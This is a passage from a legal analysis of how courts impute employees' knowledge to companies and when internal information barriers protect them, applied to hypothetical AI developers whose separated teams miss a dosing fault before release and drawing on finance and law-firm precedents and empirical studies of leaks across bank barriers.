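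The D.C. Circuit added that a claimant may be able to establish deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard by proving that a contractor's structure prevented the contractor from learning the facts that made its claims false. A company could therefore defeat the pool argument and still have its firewall policy used as evidence against it.

### Why courts add up facts more readily than intent

The same judges drew on two of their court's earlier decisions. In *Saba v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1996), the court held that an employer may be liable for its employees' negligent acts, but that those acts do not combine into a wrongful corporate intent. In a 2009 case against Philip Morris, it doubted that a court could infer intent to defraud merely because a company's public statements contradicted what its employees collectively knew.

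This distinction makes sense because separate facts can be added together, whereas an intention to deceive depends on how one person's beliefs relate to what that person says. If one bank clerk knows that a customer withdrew $5,500 in the morning and another knows that he withdrew $5,500 in the afternoon, he has withdrawn $11,000 even if nobody adds the two amounts. But a tester who knows that a model is dangerous and makes no public statement has not lied, and neither has a marketing manager who calls it safe and believes it. Combining what they know shows that the company's statement was false, and perhaps that the company was careless, but not that anyone lied.

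*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* uses the example of a tax preparer to show the danger of ignoring this. An employee files a return without realising that it contains false information, while a colleague who knows the truth is at home sick. If a court could freely combine the colleague's knowledge with the employee's act, it could convict the firm even though neither of them acted dishonestly. One person in this example knows the whole truth, and the dispute is about combining her knowledge with someone else's innocent act, so the same problem arises in variant A if a customer accuses the developer of fraud.

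### Securities fraud

Investors who sue for securities fraud in the United States must prove "scienter", a guilty state of mind such as an intent to deceive. The law firm Goodwin's August newsletter, *Securities Snapshot* (2026), describes how a Texas federal judge explained this to the jury in a case against Exxon Mobil. Exxon had counted a Canadian oil sands operation among its proved reserves for 2015 and taken no write-downs, while competitors wrote off more than $200 billion as prices fell. It later removed the operation's reserves from its books and took a charge of about $2 billion, mostly on gas assets in the Rocky Mountains. Investors claimed it had known of the problems all along.

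The judge told the jurors that Exxon could have the required state of mind only if "a single corporate official" had it. They could consider the official who made, ordered or approved the statement, and anyone who had supplied information or wording for it. They could not combine what different employees knew to establish that state of mind. After a fourteen-day trial they found for Exxon and its officers on every claim. Goodwin calls the instruction a "critical shield" for companies, though the jurors may have found for Exxon because they thought its statements were true.

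Under an instruction like this, a barrier can help a company in a way that it cannot under the general agency rule. This kind of fraud usually requires the same person to have the knowledge and make the statement, and a firewall can separate those roles, though it does not cancel imputation. If a safety tester helps to draft a misleading paragraph for investors, the jury can consider what she knew. If the firewall keeps her out of the drafting, her knowledge does not count against the company unless someone responsible for the statement learned the same thing.

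The requirement also matters before trial, because under federal law a judge will dismiss the case unless investors set out facts that support a strong inference of scienter. The Third Circuit (2025) upheld the dismissal of a claim by stockholders in Innovative, a company whose tenant had committed fraud. The judges accepted that one of Innovative's statements was plausibly false or misleading, but found no strong inference that the person who made it had scienter.

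Some judges make that inference easier to draw by assuming that senior executives know about their company's "core operations". In April 2026 SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, filed a brief arguing that a Ninth Circuit panel applied this idea too loosely in a case against Funko, a maker of collectible toys (SIFMA, 2026). If the panel's approach spreads, a chief executive may struggle to persuade a judge at this early stage that a firewall kept her from learning of a serious fault in the company's main product. But the inference concerns what one executive knew, so it would give a claimant in variant C little help unless some executive had all three facts.

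### When the barrier worked perfectly

If the developer in variant C can prove that its barrier never leaked, that is good evidence that nobody combined the three facts. But some legal claims require only that somebody should have combined them.

People injured by unsafe products can sue for negligence, and constructive knowledge is enough for that claim. The developer cannot defend itself simply by pointing to the barrier, because it built the barrier. It has to show that keeping the teams apart was reasonable given the danger. That would be easier if the barrier protected a customer's secrets and someone above it reviewed reports from both sides, and harder if it served mainly to keep fault reports from the people deciding whether to release the model.

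A fraud claim or a criminal charge usually requires more than negligence. Wilful blindness can be enough, but a firewall that managers adopted two years earlier for general reasons is poor evidence of it. They cannot have been avoiding a fact they did not yet suspect. A decision to keep the firewall in place after somebody warns them is much better evidence.

Diamantis illustrates another limit with a gas pipeline that explodes because its operators did not follow safety standards. Back-office staff knew the standards, and field staff knew how the company was running the pipeline. He supposes that the two departments used to talk until an executive, worried about criminal liability, stopped them. Diamantis thinks this is morally equivalent to knowledge, but that wilful blindness would probably not cover it because the executive kept other people ignorant rather than himself.

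He may be drawing that line too sharply. In the deep-fryer case in the US Supreme Court, Pentalpha didn't tell its lawyer that the design was a copy, but the lawyer was also the person who would have told Pentalpha about the patent. Withholding that fact from him was a way for the company to avoid learning of the patent. An executive who suspects a danger and separates the only people who could confirm it to him has done much the same. Diamantis's point holds for an executive who suspects no particular danger and only wants fewer employees to know enough to incriminate the company. That is a plausible motive for a firewall, and neither wilful blindness nor the rule requiring one knowing employee deals with it well.

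### Diamantis's proposal

Diamantis thinks that courts have confused information with knowledge. Somebody who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has enough information to work out whether she has five dollars, but she does not know until she adds the amounts and gets $4.94. A court that pools what employees know gets only a list of facts. To convict the company, it must usually add a conclusion that no employee has drawn, and Diamantis argues that the First Circuit judges did so without acknowledging it. Yet a court that attributed every conclusion that follows from the list would treat the company as logically omniscient.

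Under his test, a company knows whatever an employee knows through the job. It also knows any conclusion that follows from what its employees know, provided that the conclusion is not too distant. Distance depends on two things:

- Effort is what it would cost this particular company to design, set up and run a system that gathered the facts and put some employee in a position to draw the conclusion. The higher the cost, the more distant the conclusion.
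- Obviousness is the proportion of comparable companies, judged by such things as size, industry and complexity, whose systems would have led an employee to the conclusion. The higher the proportion, the nearer the conclusion.

Both thresholds have to be demanding, or the test would become a test of negligence. Diamantis says a mere majority of comparable companies might show what was reasonable. For a conclusion to count as knowledge, he says, it must have been available to a significant supermajority and have required relatively little effort. Expert witnesses would give evidence on both points. He leaves policymakers to decide how distant is too distant. Although he designed the test for criminal law, he thinks courts could adapt it to civil claims.

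Part of its appeal is that the existing rules give companies opposite incentives. If prosecutors must find one employee who knew everything, a company benefits from dividing information so that nobody does. Diamantis cites a 1987 English case about a ferry that capsized, in which the operator avoided liability for manslaughter because the negligence was spread thinly among many employees. If courts instead combine what all employees know, a company has to collect and analyse all the information its staff hold, well past the point where doing so prevents much harm. *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* quotes a federal judge's warning that imputing every employee's knowledge "would likely paralyze a corporation". It also quotes Bradley Bondi, who argued in 2009 that if the Securities and Exchange Commission relied on collective scienter, it would conflict with Supreme Court decisions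 that distinguish scienter from negligence.

Diamantis admits some of his own test's drawbacks. Expert witnesses are expensive, and companies would find it harder to predict whether a court would treat them as knowing something. He accepts these drawbacks because he thinks the existing rules work so badly.

The comparison with other companies is a more serious weakness. If a whole industry keeps its testers away from its product teams, few companies will have systems that could connect the facts, and the conclusion will not count as obvious for any of them. Diamantis replies that governments can change industry practice through regulation and decisions about whom to prosecute. That may take years, and until then the companies with the worst practices would be judged against one another. Leading AI developers are also few and secretive about their internal procedures, so an expert might have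 little to compare.

The effort factor can favour companies that have neglected compliance. As Diamantis acknowledges, a company with poor systems and inexperienced staff has to spend more to reach the same conclusion, which makes the conclusion more distant. Neither effort nor obviousness measures motive, although Diamantis criticises the rule requiring a single knowing employee partly because it ignores why two departments stopped talking. An executive who cut the connection to avoid prosecution would get the same result as one whose software failed, if reconnecting the departments cost the same and comparable companies behaved the same way.

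### Variant C

If a court only pools the three teams' knowledge, it will treat the developer as having known about the confusion over units, the popularity of medical questions and the missing filter, but not as having known that the model was dangerous, because nobody had drawn that conclusion.

On the broader reading that Diamantis finds in the Bank of New England case, the court would also attribute the conclusion to the developer. But this conclusion is less certain than a sum of cheques, because a model that confuses units in exercises may not do so when a parent asks how much medicine to give a child. At most, the developer knew of a risk that users would receive doses wrong by a factor of a thousand, with no standard warning to make them check. That could be enough to make the word "safe" misleading. To prove wilful wrongdoing, prosecutors would still have to show that an employee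 acted wilfully or that the developer was flagrantly indifferent.

The result would be different if the developer had billed a federal agency for a model that it had certified as safe, because the reasoning in Science Applications would then apply. The government could not rely on pooled knowledge. It would have to show that a particular employee knew of the danger or recklessly disregarded it, or that the firewall itself amounted to deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard. The government's case would be much stronger if an engineer had warned that the firewall would hide faults of this kind and the developer had kept it anyway. Without evidence of that sort, the developer should win.

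It would probably also win a securities-fraud case, because the person who called the model safe knew none of the three facts. Even if the head of the arithmetic team had supplied the wording, she knew only about the confusion over units.

The developer is most exposed to a negligence claim. Checking a model's known faults against its common uses is an ordinary precaution before release, and retiring a safety filter should prompt someone to ask what the filter was for. A claimant would have to prove that a careful developer would have made the connection, but not that anyone at the company actually made it.

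Wilful blindness fails on these facts because nobody suspected anything. But suppose that a release manager hears about the confusion over units, thinks it very likely that medical answers are affected, and tells the teams not to compare their findings until after 10 March. She then holds the belief and has taken the deliberate step that the test requires. Since deciding on releases is her job, a court would probably impute her knowledge to the developer.

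Under Diamantis's test, little effort was needed, since one meeting or a shared list of known faults and retired safeguards would probably have brought the facts together. The outcome therefore depends mainly on what comparable developers did. If nearly all of them held a joint review that would have caught the problem, this developer counts as having known about it. If only a little over half did, it was careless but did not know. If most of them used firewalls to keep the same three teams apart, it also did not know, however easily it could have found out.

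## Areas of law where a barrier does stop imputation

Under Diamantis's test a sensible barrier might count in a company's favour, but no court has to apply that test. In finance and legal practice, regulators and judges already give barriers some credit. A barrier can sometimes stop the law from imputing to a bank what its merger advisers know, and it can let a law firm keep a client it would otherwise have to give up. Most of the conditions for this treatment are hard to transfer to an AI developer.

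### Financial firms in the UK

Suppose a bank's corporate advisers know that a client company is close to collapse. A broker elsewhere in the bank, who doesn't know this, recommends the company's shares to a retired teacher. The Financial Conduct Authority's Conduct of Business Sourcebook (COBS) governs how the bank must treat her, and how some of its rules apply may depend on whether the bank acted "with knowledge". Under ordinary imputation, the advisers' knowledge would count as the bank's.

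The FCA rule in SYSC 10.2 changes that result. A firm does not act with knowledge if, "as a result of" a Chinese wall set up under the same section, none of the relevant individuals involved on its behalf acts with that knowledge. The barrier must therefore be the reason for their ignorance. If the broker was unaware only because nobody at the bank happened to tell him, the rule does not help the bank.

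The protection applies only to COBS and to the Client Assets Sourcebook (CASS), which deals with looking after customers' money and investments. The regulator accused Banque Havilland of breaching Principle 1, which is in neither, so even a perfect barrier would not have given the bank this protection. A firm can use the rule only to the extent that one side of the barrier carries on regulated financial business or provides closely related services. The firm must also monitor the barrier and keep it effective.

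A firm that meets these conditions also has a defence if the FCA takes action against it, or a customer sues it for damages, for failing to disclose or use the information behind the barrier. The Financial Services Act 2012 gives it a further defence to certain charges of making misleading statements or creating misleading impressions. Those offences concern investments and financial benchmarks, so this defence would not ordinarily help a developer that had called a dangerous model safe.

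Companies in the same group may also withhold information from one another where an established arrangement between them requires it. This permission does not remove any duty arising outside COBS to pass on or use information, so even in finance, a company with a barrier may still have to act on what it has learned.

### Insider dealing in the United States and Australia

Under the eCFR's *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases*, an American rule on insider dealing, a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the person trading was aware of the information at the time. That person can be a bank. For example, a bank's merger advisers might learn on Monday that a buyer is about to bid for a company, and on Tuesday one of the bank's traders, who knows nothing of the bid, might buy the company's shares. Ordinary imputation would make the bank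 aware of the bid when it bought the shares.

Paragraph (c)(2) of the rule, SEC Rule 10b5-1, gives the bank a defence if it can demonstrate two things:

1. The individual who made the investment decision on the bank's behalf was not aware of the information.
2. The bank had implemented reasonable policies and procedures, taking into account the nature of its business, to ensure that people making investment decisions would not break the insider-dealing laws.

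The bank must meet both conditions. It fails the first if a friend in the merger department passed the information to the trader by telephone, however good its policies were, and it fails the second if it had no policies and the trader was unaware only by luck. The policies must also have been "implemented", which a bank would struggle to show if staff could get at sensitive information with a shared password, as the SEC alleged they could at the trading firm Virtu.

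A barrier is only one of the example policies in the rule. The bank can instead restrict all trading in a company's shares while it holds inside information about that company. The bank loses some business this way, but it no longer has to prove that nobody passed the information on. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be to hold back a release while a serious safety finding is unresolved, even if the product team does not know the reason.

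Australia's defence is stricter in one respect. AustLII's *Corporations Act 2001* (2001) reproduces section 1043A, which bans trading by someone who possesses inside information and knows, or ought reasonably to know, that it is inside information. Section 1043F makes an exception for companies. A company does not break the ban merely because one of its officers or employees has the information, provided that it meets three conditions:

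1. Somebody other than that officer or employee decided to make the trade.
2. At the time, the company had arrangements in operation that could reasonably be expected to keep the information from the decision-maker, and to prevent anyone who had it from advising her on the trade.
3. Nobody in fact passed her the information or gave her that advice.

The references to advice cover a case that the American wording leaves open to argument. Suppose a merger adviser tells the trader, "I'd buy those shares this week," and gives no reason. She still doesn't know about the bid, so in the United States the bank could at least argue that she was unaware of the information, but in Australia it has lost the defence. Under the Australian Government's *Corporations Act 2001* (2024), a court that finds a breach may cancel the agreement to trade, or even the firm's licence to provide financial services.

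### Accountants and solicitors in England

English judges developed the rules on barriers at professional firms through case law. In these cases the court decides whether a firm may keep acting against someone whose confidential information it holds, not what the firm knew.

Lord Millett's test in the KPMG case has two stages. At the first, which the case summary *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* quotes, the former client must show that the firm has information that is confidential to him, that he has not agreed to its disclosure, and that the information is or may be relevant to a new matter in which the new client's interests are or may be opposed to his own. The firm must then satisfy the court that there is no real risk of disclosure. A real risk is more than fanciful or theoretical, but it need not be substantial.

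KPMG had trouble meeting that standard partly because it had set up its barrier for a single job. On 3 July 1998 its partners met their solicitors, concluded that they could accept the investigation in Brunei, and began setting up the barrier. According to the House of Lords judgment, they did not tell the prince about the new work or ask for his consent. About fifty people worked on the investigation. Eleven of them had previously worked for the prince, though KPMG maintained that none of the eleven had his confidential information. The London forensic accounting department had done most of the work on his earlier project and was now to supply staff for the new one.

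CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) quotes Lord Millett's comparison of KPMG with financial firms, where he said good practice required established arrangements between separate departments. KPMG's arrangements were within a single department whose staff moved from project to project, which he thought made accidental disclosure very hard to prevent. He also wanted a barrier to be an established part of a firm's structure, so that it did not depend on sworn statements staff made for the occasion.

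Lord Hope added a practical reason for being strict. After a leak, the former client may find it very difficult to prove who disclosed the information, to whom, and what harm followed. Damages may then be a poor substitute for stopping the firm in advance.

Later judges were more willing to accept improvised barriers. Within months, the judge in the Robson Rhodes case allowed one on the conditions described earlier. Humphreys & Co.'s *Chinese walls* describes two more decisions from 1999. In one, the judge held that a firm of solicitors had not done enough to protect confidential information. In the other, the court tried to uphold the barrier without departing from the strict test.

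In *Glencairn v PS Inc* (2020), the Court of Appeal limited the strict test. Glencairn, a glassware maker, had sued Dartington Crystal over the design of a whisky glass and settled after a confidential mediation. Dartington's solicitors, a small firm called Virtuoso, were also defending a Canadian manufacturer known as Final Touch against a similar claim by Glencairn. On the day of the mediation, Virtuoso put up a barrier between the two teams. The Final Touch team worked in Leeds and most of the Dartington team in London, and only three people on the Dartington team could open that team's files.

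Glencairn wanted the court to stop Virtuoso acting for Final Touch, because the firm might reveal the terms on which Glencairn had been prepared to settle. It argued that the barrier was improvised and that colleagues in such a small firm could not really be kept apart. Its barrister produced pictures from the firm's website showing lawyers from both teams at the same table.

Glencairn lost. The appeal judges held that a firm has to disprove the risk of a leak only where it has, or had, a true fiduciary relationship with the person complaining, such as a solicitor's relationship of trust with a client. Virtuoso had only ever acted against Glencairn, so Glencairn had to prove that the barrier did not work. The judges also held that whether a barrier works is a question of fact, and that the law does not require it to be part of a firm's permanent structure.

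Two features of the case weaken its support for small-firm barriers. Glencairn had not challenged the honesty of the Virtuoso solicitor who said her team knew nothing of the confidential terms. The judges also thought Glencairn had itself disclosed part of the settlement, by openly filing evidence about a conversation in which the other side's American lawyer allegedly described it.

### Law firms in the United States

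American courts speak of imputed knowledge when a lawyer changes firms. *Kirk v. First American Title Insurance Company*, a 2010 California appeal reproduced on FindLaw, arose from a seventeen-minute telephone call. Lawyers suing First American hoped to hire Gary Cohen as a consultant because he had been a senior official at the state's insurance department. They told him their theories of the case and what they thought the claims were worth, but he did not take the job.

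More than a year later, Cohen joined the San Francisco office of a large law firm, Sonnenschein. Four weeks after that, First American's lawyers moved to the firm's Los Angeles and St Louis offices. The claimants' lawyers objected two days later. That night Sonnenschein sent a memorandum to all its lawyers, paralegals and secretaries. In it, the firm barred Cohen from working on the claims, looking at the documents or receiving any of the fees, and told everyone who might work on the claims not to discuss them with him.

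The trial judge disqualified the whole firm, holding that no barrier could prevent disqualification. The appeal judges reversed that decision. They accepted that the law should presume that a lawyer's confidential knowledge has spread to his new firm, but held that the firm can rebut the presumption with evidence of an effective barrier. But no barrier is enough if the lawyer actually represented one side and then joined the other side's firm in the same case.

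Two elements are essential. The firm must put up the barrier when the conflict first arises, and it must take measures to prevent a leak. Sworn statements that nobody said anything are not enough by themselves. The judges also quoted five typical elements of a barrier from an earlier case:

1. The firm separates the lawyers physically, geographically and by department.
2. It prohibits discussion of confidential matters and punishes breaches.
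3. It has rules and procedures that prevent access to confidential files and information.
4. It keeps the disqualified lawyer from sharing in the profits of the case.
5. It provides continuing education in professional responsibility.

A firm does not need all five. The judges also saw value in telling the former client about the barrier, and in ensuring that the disqualified lawyer neither supervises nor reports to anyone working on the case. A lawyer may feel obliged to help if their boss is running the case, and has a financial reason to help if they will share the fee.

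The appeal judges did not decide that Sonnenschein's barrier was good enough. Cohen had spent 3.35 hours on another case for First American that the memorandum did not cover, and had at first forgotten about it. The trial judge treated this as a breach, but the appeal judges found no evidence that the work had been used in the claims behind the barrier. Because Cohen had since left the firm, they sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether he had passed on any confidential information while he was there.

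The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.10, a template for the states' own professional rules, gives firms a similar exception. Epstein Becker Green's *Rule 1.10* (2023) reproduces the general prohibition, under which lawyers in a firm may not knowingly represent a client if the conflict rules would stop any one of them from doing so alone. Since 2009, a firm has been able to take the case if the conflict comes from a lawyer's work at a previous firm, provided it screens that lawyer in time from any part in the matter, gives the lawyer none of the fee, and promptly sends the affected former client a written notice describing the barrier. The client can then ask for certificates that the firm is complying, as FindLaw's text of the California judgment explains.

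Not all states have accepted this. The California judges counted twelve that allowed screening whatever the lawyer's earlier role, and another twelve that limited it. When a lawyer holds material information, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Supreme Judicial Court Rules* let his new firm screen him only if neither his involvement nor his information was enough to give the firm's client a substantial benefit.

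### What the defences have in common

The defences differ in detail, but a company that relies on one usually needs five things:

1. A rule that grants the defence. The bank has a regulation or statute, and the law firm has a professional rule or a decided case. A company cannot create the defence by writing its own policy.
2. A duty to someone outside. The American insider-dealing rule covers trades that breach a duty of trust or confidence to the company whose shares they are, its shareholders or the source of the information. Professional firms owe confidentiality to the people who trusted them with secrets.
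3. A barrier built beforehand. It has to be in operation before the trade, or before confidential information can reach the people working on a new case.
4. Proof that it worked. The firm usually has to supply this, although Glencairn had to prove that Virtuoso's barrier had failed.
5. A decider who did not know. If the trader has the information, or an executive above the wall has it and orders the trade, the bank loses the defence even if the rest of its barrier is sound.

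The second condition is the least uniform across these areas of law. Australia's section 1043A applies to anyone who possesses inside information, even if they owe no one a duty, and SYSC 10.2 does not expressly require the information to be an outsider's secret. In practice, though, banks often have the information because a client entrusted it to them.

The third is also looser than Lord Millett wanted, since courts have accepted barriers that firms built for a single matter. But courts have not accepted barriers that were put up late. In California, it is too late once a judge has to order the firm to put one up.

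### Whether AI developers have an equivalent

An AI developer can use some of these defences when they cover its activities. Rule 10b5-1(c)(2), for example, is available to any organisation that trades in securities. Suppose a partner company tells a developer's engineers about an unannounced merger, and the developer's finance staff, who know nothing about it, buy the partner's shares. With reasonable policies in place, the developer could rely on the defence just as a bank could. A law firm acting for the developer could also screen a newly hired lawyer.

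None of these rules covers a decision to release a model or a statement that the model is safe. No widely known AI statute or court decision gives developers an equivalent defence for their own safety findings. AI legislation is new and changes quickly, so a developer would still need to check the particular statute it was being sued under.

In variant A, the developer could probably meet the last three conditions. Its firewall was in place before the safety team found the dosing problem, it might be able to show from its access logs that nothing leaked, and the product team did not know of the problem. But no rule grants it the defence and it owed no outsider a duty to keep the result from its own staff, and better access controls would not change that.

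### Extending the defence by analogy

The developer's lawyer could ask a court to create the missing rule. Judges sometimes do this without waiting for legislators, as in the Kirk case. California's professional rules at the time did not cover vicarious disqualification, and the state's Supreme Court had left the effect of screening open. The appeal judges reasoned that lawyers in large firms no longer all work together, so courts should not assume that they share everything. They also noted that California already accepted barriers around former government lawyers, paralegals and expert witnesses. They said a barrier's effectiveness depends on the firm's precautions, not on where the person used to work.

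Both points could apply to a large AI developer, whose safety testers and sales staff may work in different cities and never meet. If a barrier can keep news of a merger from a bank's traders, similar controls should be able to keep a test result from a product team.

Strict imputation is also arguably unfair. First American had spent more than $5.5 million on lawyers in the related cases, and disqualification would have forced it to start again because of a telephone call it took no part in. A developer might similarly complain that strict imputation penalises it for hiring a large red team or accepting a partner's secrets. A defence with demanding conditions could encourage developers to separate their teams properly, keep records and monitor access.

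These arguments show only that a barrier can work. In the Kirk case, the court presumed that confidential information had spread through the firm, so evidence that it had not spread could rebut that presumption. The general agency rule does not rest on such a presumption.

Another difference is that a trader who does not know about a takeover cannot exploit it, but a product manager who does not know that a model recommends dangerous drug doses may release it, and patients may be hurt.

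The developer can fairly reply that SYSC 10.2 can protect the bank that sold shares to the retired teacher, even though she would have been better off if the broker had known what his colleagues knew. The law therefore sometimes allows a firm to rely on a barrier against a customer whom the barrier has harmed.

But the bank dealt with two outsiders whose interests conflicted, a corporate client entitled to confidentiality and a teacher who would have benefited from disclosure. The regulator settled that conflict in advance, for firms it supervises and on conditions it can enforce. Variant A involves no second outsider whose confidential information needs protecting.

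The comparison is even weaker because the developer's customers have not agreed to the firewall and probably do not know that it exists. Under the Law Society of New South Wales guidelines, a firm's new client acknowledges in writing that it will not receive the former client's secrets, and agrees to the firm acting on that basis. A sentence in the developer's terms of service would hardly put its customers in the same position as a client choosing its lawyer. Even with a barrier, according to the guidelines, the firm still owes each client a duty of undivided loyalty.

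Even the professional rules are a poor fit for teams that have always belonged to the same organisation. Under Opinion 18-02, summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*, screening is available only when a lawyer joins a firm, not to insulate existing members from one another's conflicts. A developer's safety and product teams are much more like existing members than like a lawyer arriving with another firm's secrets.

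The analogy is therefore poor for variant A but more reasonable for variant B, where another company disclosed the danger under a confidentiality agreement. In variant B the developer owes that company a duty of silence, and the established exception for an outsider's confidence may already help the developer. Even so, someone above the wall could delay the release without telling the product team why, much as a bank can ban trading, although an unexplained delay might lead the team to guess that something was wrong.

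## How written barriers perform in practice

Variant A takes for granted that the developer's barrier worked. Experience in finance, where regulators inspect firms' barriers, suggests that this may be generous.

### Virtu

Virtu Americas, a broker-dealer, carried out orders for large institutional customers and also traded shares for its own profit. Its traders could have made money from knowing what the customers were buying. Virtu told customers that it kept the businesses apart through "information barriers" and "systemic separation between business groups". Constantine Cannon's *Virtu Agrees to Pay $2.5M to Settle SEC Lawsuit Concerning Customer Data* (2025) quotes both phrases from the regulator's complaint.

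The SEC (2023) sued Virtu Americas and its parent company, alleging that this separation did not extend to a database of completed customer orders. From about January 2018 to the start of April 2019, practically anyone at Virtu Americas and its affiliates, including traders, could open the database with either of two generic logins that staff widely knew and often shared. It contained customers' names, what they had bought or sold, and the prices and volumes. A trader could have seen that a large customer had been buying a share all day, guessed that it would continue the next morning, and bought first. Some customers had asked how Virtu handled this data. According to the SEC, Virtu falsely told some customers that only employees who needed the data could see it.

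Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) adds that, in the SEC's account, Virtu identified the weaknesses in August 2018 but did not fix them until April 2019. Investment Executive's *SEC alleges Virtu failed to guard client data* reported that Virtu rejected the allegations and suggested the case was politically motivated. According to the radio station KELO-FM, Virtu also said that it voluntarily told the SEC about the problem in 2019, and that it arose around the time a newly acquired business was moved into a back-office database. If so, the barrier failed during a routine system change, because data was moved without its old restrictions.

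Alston & Bird notes that the SEC made no finding of improper trading. The SEC did not need to show that a trader had used the data, because Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, which now contains the 1988 duty to keep written procedures, requires firms to enforce those procedures and to design them reasonably to prevent misuse. A firm can therefore break the law by having an inadequate barrier, even if no one misuses the information.

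This also spared the SEC from having to prove who had looked at the data. The log of a shared account may show when somebody opened a database, but not who it was. Shared logins like those the SEC described would make it hard for a regulator to prove that a particular trader had looked, and just as hard for the firm to prove that none had. That would be a particular problem for a bank relying on its barrier as a defence to insider dealing.

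On 2 December 2025, a federal judge in New York entered a final judgment that both sides had agreed to. Virtu Americas accepted a $2.5 million penalty and a permanent order not to violate Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). The SEC dropped its other claims, including all those against the parent company.

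The SEC's case against Virtu is a weak precedent because it settled before any court decided whether the firm had designed reasonable safeguards. According to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025), lawyers for both sides told the judge in August 2024 that no earlier cases on Section 15(g) were on point. The judge refused to dismiss the suit because the parties first had to gather evidence about the safeguards (Scharf, *Virtu Financial Can't Cut Down SEC's Information Security Suit*, 2024).

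Section 15(g) covers broker-dealers, so an ordinary AI developer has no such duty. But Virtu was also sued over what it had said about its barrier. The claims that the SEC dropped alleged that Virtu had misled its customers, and they required proof only of negligence. Shareholders also sued over Virtu's statements about its safeguards, and in March 2025 another federal judge let their suit proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virtu Financial Investors Advance Suit Over Trading Data Access* (2025). A developer that describes its firewall to partners or investors should check that the description matches the permissions on its systems.

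### Testing barriers with trading records

The SEC alleged only that Virtu's traders could have looked. Whether information actually crosses barriers is harder to establish. Tuch (2014) points out in *Financial Conglomerates and Chinese Walls* that its spread rarely leaves a trace and that the witnesses are likely to be accomplices. A suspiciously profitable trade may also result from luck or skill.

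Tuch suggests a statistical way to detect leaks. An investigator would take the return a bank earned on shares about which it held confidential information and compare it with three others. The first is the return on the rest of the bank's portfolio. If that is no better than the market's, the bank's traders are probably not unusually skilled. The second is the return similar firms earned on the same shares, in case those companies were simply good investments. The third is the bank's own return on the same shares when it had no confidential information, in case it just understands those companies well. If only the original return is high, a leak is the most likely explanation. The method needs many trades, so it cannot show that a barrier failed in a particular deal. Tuch also expects that experts would argue over the statistics and that some banks would try to game them.

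Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2026), in *Know Your Customer*, come closest to such a test. They combined the German central bank's register of loans with the financial regulator's record of every trade by banks with a German licence. Their sample has 47 banks that regularly traded the shares of 618 listed companies between 2012 and 2017, and covers about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as profit warnings and takeovers. They treated a bank as having a lending relationship with a company if it was the company's largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of its loans. Borrowers tell their lenders things the market does not know, and the banks' barriers should keep that information from the traders.

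One of their measures counts how often a bank traded in the right direction in the two weeks before the news and reversed the position afterwards. A bank that decided both trades by tossing a coin would do this 25% of the time. For unscheduled announcements that moved the share price by more than 2%, banks without a lending relationship did it 25.8% of the time. A lending relationship added 6.2 percentage points. The authors also valued the banks' trading positions daily and found an extra profit of roughly €400,000 per quarter on each borrower's shares. Relationship banks had eleven such borrowers on average. The banks made nothing, on average, on other companies' shares.

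The main rival explanation is expertise. A bank that lends to chemical companies may simply understand chemical companies. Several findings count against this:

- The banks had no significant advantage once the lending relationship had ended, although expertise would not vanish so quickly.
- The effect was three times as large in the quarter after a new loan, when the borrower had probably just handed over fresh information.
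- Some events, such as mergers, involved both a borrower and a company to which the bank did not lend. The bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade that other company's shares successfully around the joint event, but showed no such skill around the company's other news.

Some of the trading looks deliberate. Banks built their winning positions in borrowers' shares through many small trades. Their advantage also disappeared for news that moved the price by more than 10%, and almost all the prosecutions that the German regulator had disclosed involved moves of that size. Haselmann and colleagues acknowledge that a bank may split up a purchase innocently, to avoid pushing up the price. But trading partners who could see which bank they were dealing with gave it worse prices on its borrowers' shares than on others, which suggests they suspected it knew more than they did.

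The study could not observe information changing hands. It also did not compare different banks' barriers, so its results cannot show whether a stricter barrier would have leaked less.

In an earlier study, *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, Massa and Rehman (2008) found that investment funds in the same group as a bank bought far more shares in the bank's borrowers after a loan than unaffiliated funds did. These holdings beat the funds' other shares in the same industries by up to 1.6% a month. The pattern appeared mostly in funds near the lending bank and in young, small and poorly performing fund families. Massa and Rehman attribute it to informal channels such as personal acquaintance, but a fund near its bank may also be near the borrower, and might pick up local news without the bank's help.

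A takeover study, publicised by the press-release service Newswise, found a starker difference. Before a merger announcement, funds bought shares in over 22% of the target companies that an affiliated investment bank was advising, but in only 2% of other targets. The targets' share prices rose by an average of 20% around the announcement. Part of the gap could arise if funds and advisers in the same group tend to follow the same companies. Tuch's comparisons are designed to test this kind of explanation.

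*Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks*, by Avci, Schipani and Seyhun, has the most dramatic but least reliable figures. It uses reports that investment advisers must file with the SEC when they trade in a client company's shares, covering 1,570 trades between 1975 and 2016. Trades of more than 10,000 shares beat the market by 25.4% over the following year, and large sales did so by 36.4%. Large purchases showed no significant gain, so the advisers seem to have profited mainly from bad news about their clients.

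But the article states that it first required trades to show an abnormal profit above 5%, and a sample chosen for its profits will look profitable. It is unclear whether the article applied this filter throughout, since it also reports average gains of 1% or less for company officers in the first month. It compares the advisers with the market rather than with the same advisers' trades in other shares, so it separates leaked information from skill less well than the German study does. Nejat Seyhun, one of the article's authors, had already called Chinese walls "porous and ineffective" in 2008.

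By contrast, a 2012 study by Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, cited by Haselmann and colleagues, found little sign of informed trading before takeovers or earnings announcements. It examined trades by the clients of investment banks that were advising on deals, along with the banks' own market-making (standing ready to buy and sell shares). Griffin and colleagues argued that their trade-by-trade data cast doubt on studies based on less detailed records, typically quarterly lists of holdings. That criticism does not apply to the German study, which also uses individual trades. Both results could be correct, because a bank might guard its secrets from clients better than from its own trading desk.

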